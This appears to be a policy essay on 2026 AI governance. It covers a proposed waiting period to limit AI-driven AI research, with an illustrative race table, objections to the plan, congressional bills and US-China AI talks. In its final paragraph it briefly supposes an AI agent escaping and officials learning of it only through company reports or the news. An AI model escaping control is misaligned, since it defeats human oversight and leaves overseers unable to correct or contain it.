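At the end of November, Amodei asked Congress for a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of AI research done by AI, and a broader power to set the pace of frontier AI development. Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, because of AI's benefits and because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. But the November plan goes well beyond the June one, as it would let the government block risky training as well as risky releases, and companies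 would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better successor with little human involvement. However good AI becomes at research, a wait of 60 to 90 days allows at most four to six such steps a year. The company could still sell the new model during the wait.

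A made-up example shows how the wait would affect a race. In it, each generation of models takes half as long to build as the one before, because AI does more of the work. The first takes six months, the next three, and so on. The table gives the number of months until each generation is ready at a leading company that never waits, at one that waits 75 days (about 2.5 months) each time, and at a foreign rival that starts six months later and never waits.

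| Generation | Leader, no waits | Leader, with waits | Rival, no waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 11.5 | 15 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 15.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 18.8 | 17.3 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 21.6 | 17.6 |

The leader stays ahead for three generations and then falls behind. Under an American speed limit, the United States would lose little of its lead at first and most of it when AI is doing nearly all the research, which is also when people would most want the limit. On these numbers, the United States could start alone but would need an agreement with China within about a year and a half. The result depends on each generation taking half as long as the last, which may never happen. A rival with less computing power, or one that mostly copies the leader, would also catch up more slowly.

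Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic, acting on its own, delayed its next model by six weeks and moved over 100 employees to safety work. This is the problem described in the think tank's fourth criterion, in which a cautious company loses time and its rivals don't. A law that applied to every American developer would avoid it, at least within the country.

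### The objections

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Large companies often like rules that small ones can't afford to follow, and Anthropic would gain if a speed limit froze the present ranking. Amodei also admits that the company's strategy of setting an example on safety works better when it is in the lead. But the June plan applies only above a threshold of computing power, which would spare most start-ups. The speed limit might even favour followers, because a company whose new model only matches the best existing one may not have to wait, depending on how Congress defines "much stronger". Going six weeks without a new product is also expensive, which suggests that the concern for safety is sincere, although companies delay models for other reasons too.

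Capture by the government seems at least as serious a worry. The administration that shut down Fable had been feuding with its developer for months. A president with a legal power to block training could use it against a company that refused a military contract. Amodei would restrict the power to listed risks, and the Institute for Progress made the potential for misuse one of its five criteria. But a court would have to enforce any such restriction quickly enough for it to matter.

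A more direct answer to the fear of losing to China is to slow China down as well. Both Amodei and the think tank want tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against companies that train their models on the outputs of American models. In June, Amodei called two bills before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step. But in December 2025 Trump signalled that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. By May 2026, reportedly none had arrived because China had restricted the purchases. The plan requires both limiting the pace of US development and protecting the US lead, but so far the government has adopted no such limit and has loosened one of the controls.

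It is much harder to answer the objection that nobody could check whether China was keeping its promise. Everyone can see when a company releases a model, but only people inside the company know when it lets a model design the next one. Embedded evaluators can watch for this at American companies, but China would have to admit similar outsiders or accept devices that record how its chips are used. Intelligence agencies can find large data centres without China's consent, though they would struggle to tell from outside whether the chips were serving customers or doing research. For now, treaty limits on the number of chips in a place would probably be easier to verify than limits on the work they do. This is a good reason to develop verification early, and a reason to doubt that a treaty with the November plan's speed limits is close.

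The remaining objection is that people would wait longer for new medicines and other discoveries, so more would die and growth would slow. The Institute for Progress replies that a company could use the freed computing power to serve more customers, and that even paced AI research might move much faster than today's. For medicines, approval is often the bottleneck. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, and he wants regulators to accept more AI simulation in place of slow experiments. Faster approval could save patients more time than the ten-month delay in the table would add. Software and mathematics don't need this approval, so their users would face the whole delay.

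### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress were already arguing about many of the same powers, usually as part of a deal over state laws. The House draft from June and the Senate negotiators' version from September would both override state laws. In return, the Senate version would place stricter requirements on developers than the House draft, imposing a duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models.

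Like Amodei's June plan, the Senate version would let the government stop a model. The two differ in how the government would know when to do so. Amodei wants an outside body to test for named risks in every model above the threshold. Under a duty of care, a company must take reasonable precautions, and it is mostly up to the courts to decide afterwards whether it did. Neither version includes the waiting period, which Amodei proposed only in November.

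By the end of November there was still no federal law on frontier models, and Amodei was asking Congress for one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes Amodei's November essay as a follow-up to September's call for a slowdown. Two months of support from the heads of several large AI companies had evidently not been enough to pass a bill. The dispute over preempting state laws may be part of the reason. Opponents of regulation want to remove those laws without accepting strict federal duties, and supporters won't give them up until they get those duties.

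The bill's content also matters for talks with China. If Congress gave the government the power to block models, an American president could promise that no company would cross an agreed line, and could keep that promise. With only the voluntary accord, the promise would depend on companies that may change their minds. A bill that removed state laws and put little in their place would be even worse for cooperation, because California's law is currently the main American rule requiring frontier developers to report safety incidents.

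### Beijing in May

During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors", as Lawder reported for Reuters. Bessent also said that the United States had to keep its lead and didn't want to stifle innovation. He expected to start from "US best practices, US values" and roll them out to the world, according to Newswav's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks*.

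The White House's written account, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers two new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry, but doesn't mention AI. Four days after the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The newsletter aisafetychina notes that the announcement gave no details of what the dialogue would cover. China's ambassador had earlier suggested something broader than Bessent's protocol, with a "race to the top" on safety, a phrase Amodei has also used.

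Observers disagreed about how much had happened. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) calls the agreement to talk a significant outcome that got little attention. CSIS saw little sign of progress on the main disputes and noted that the United States had issued no statement like China's. CSIS was right about May, but the agreement reappeared in firmer form in September.

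China had a fairly clear reason to want talks. Lizzi Lee, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, writes that Chinese officials first took Mythos for American hype or an excuse to restrict China's access, but then began to worry that American companies could build such tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. Bessent said China wanted to discuss guardrails because America was ahead. The two accounts are compatible and give some support to Anthropic's argument that a lead produces leverage, although the lead has so far produced only talks.

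Chips played a smaller part in the Beijing talks than in the 2024 Geneva talks. In Geneva, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy officials who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In Beijing, the US trade representative said the two sides hadn't discussed chip controls. Carnegie thinks Washington should refuse any deal that trades chips for safety promises. An offer of chips may also be worth less than it was, since Chinese officials were holding up purchases of chips that China could already have bought. Lee describes a dispute in Beijing between officials who want the computing power and others who fear depending on it.

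### Washington in September

The second meeting produced the only AI commitments that both governments put in writing. Negotiators had discussed AI during trade talks the weekend before, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November.

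The White House fact sheet contains the same two commitments, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The fact sheet adds that both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though the Chinese list still calls it AI. Each government published its own document, so neither has a shared text to hold the other to.

Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War telephone line between Washington and Moscow. Such a line is useful if an AI agent from one country attacks systems in the other and officials have to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate. But Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other, so both governments could honour the agreement without ever using the channel.

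A few days later, China called the dialogue an important pathway for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The wording suggests that China also sees the talks as being about growth, not only danger.

### Shenzhen in November

Bessent announced on 11 November that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The governments had therefore kept to their schedule, something the 2024 Geneva talks never produced. A week later Trump and Xi met again at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.

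After returning home, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed military decisions that use AI should always involve humans (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would be much broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, the evidence for the agreement is Bessent's spoken account, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. "Involve" could mean that an officer approves each target, or only that someone switched the system on. Trump separately said the two countries had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

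The table sorts the year's results by how firmly each government committed itself.

| Meeting | In both governments' documents | Announced by one government | Only said aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing on AI | China: an intergovernmental dialogue on AI | Bessent: a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September | An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | White House: a shared name, "super intelligence" | Xi: AI must stay under human control |
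| Shenzhen, November | Nothing known on military AI | US: the dialogue has begun. China: AI should always be under human control | Bessent: humans in military decisions. Trump: "joint guardrails" |

The dialogue moved up a column between May and September. The protocol on non-state actors has not, although it is probably the easiest of these ideas for both governments to accept. Neither wants criminals or terrorists to have a tool like Mythos, and banning the supply of such tools to them wouldn't limit either country's own programmes.

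### Innovation and human control

Trump and Xi described AI very differently in public. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that rules might hold back innovation, while Xi wanted humans to stay in control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Each had taken much the same position in Washington. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi's tone was more measured.

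Each government's behaviour is more mixed than its leader's speeches. In those speeches, the American president rejected global rules while the Chinese president asked for joint work on safety, which, taken at face value, supports the claim that market-led policy slows cooperation. But Trump's administration had shut down one frontier model, delayed another and collected safety promises from six companies. China's binding AI rules contain little about loss of control, and its plans for world AI governance don't limit what a developer may build. Lee expects Beijing to write guardrails for AI agents while speeding up their use, because it hopes to overtake the United States with them.

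Calling for "human control" also commits Xi to little until someone defines the term. If he proposed that neither country let AI run its own research without human approval, and offered a way to verify compliance, Trump would have a specific proposal to accept or reject. Without such a proposal, no one can know whether China would accept the limit Xi seems to be asking for. Trump is at least specific that he opposes global regulation, and that objection might not apply to a narrow bilateral agreement.

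### Growth-minded governments can talk

The September agreement counts against the strongest version of the claim, that a market-led government won't cooperate on AI safety at all. Trump's officials secured a regular dialogue and an incident channel, while the Biden administration, which took AI risk more seriously in public, left the Geneva talks without a joint statement. Promoting AI at home didn't prevent the September agreement, but market-led policy shouldn't get credit for it, since Mythos had given both governments a new reason to be afraid. American policy had also stopped being purely market-led by September, after the emergency controls in June.

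The two governments' commitments are easy for growth-minded governments to accept. A dialogue takes few resources, and neither commitment requires a company to test, delay or reveal anything, so neither conflicts with a policy of growing as fast as possible. Similarly, governments could keep the 1998 promise not to tax electronic transmissions by doing nothing. A limit on automated AI research would be different, because the US government would need a legal power over its own developers that it doesn't have. The claim about market-led policy is about agreements of that kind, and the 2026 talks haven't gone far enough to test it.

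The two countries could move closer without a new law. The Institute for Progress wants American officials to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI abilities, and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Engineers from both countries could test inspection methods on a single data centre while their governments still disagreed about whether to slow down. Paul Triolo, another contributor to DigiChina, suggests that Washington consider letting China share in the defensive uses of models like Mythos. That would give Beijing a concrete benefit, but it would also give a rival a tool for finding flaws in American software.

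The incident channel will probably be the first part to depend on domestic rules, because American officials cannot warn Beijing that an AI agent has escaped unless they know about it themselves. Neither the federal framework for frontier models nor California's law guarantees that they would. Unless Congress requires companies to report such incidents, officials may have to rely on companies to volunteer the information or learn of it from the news.
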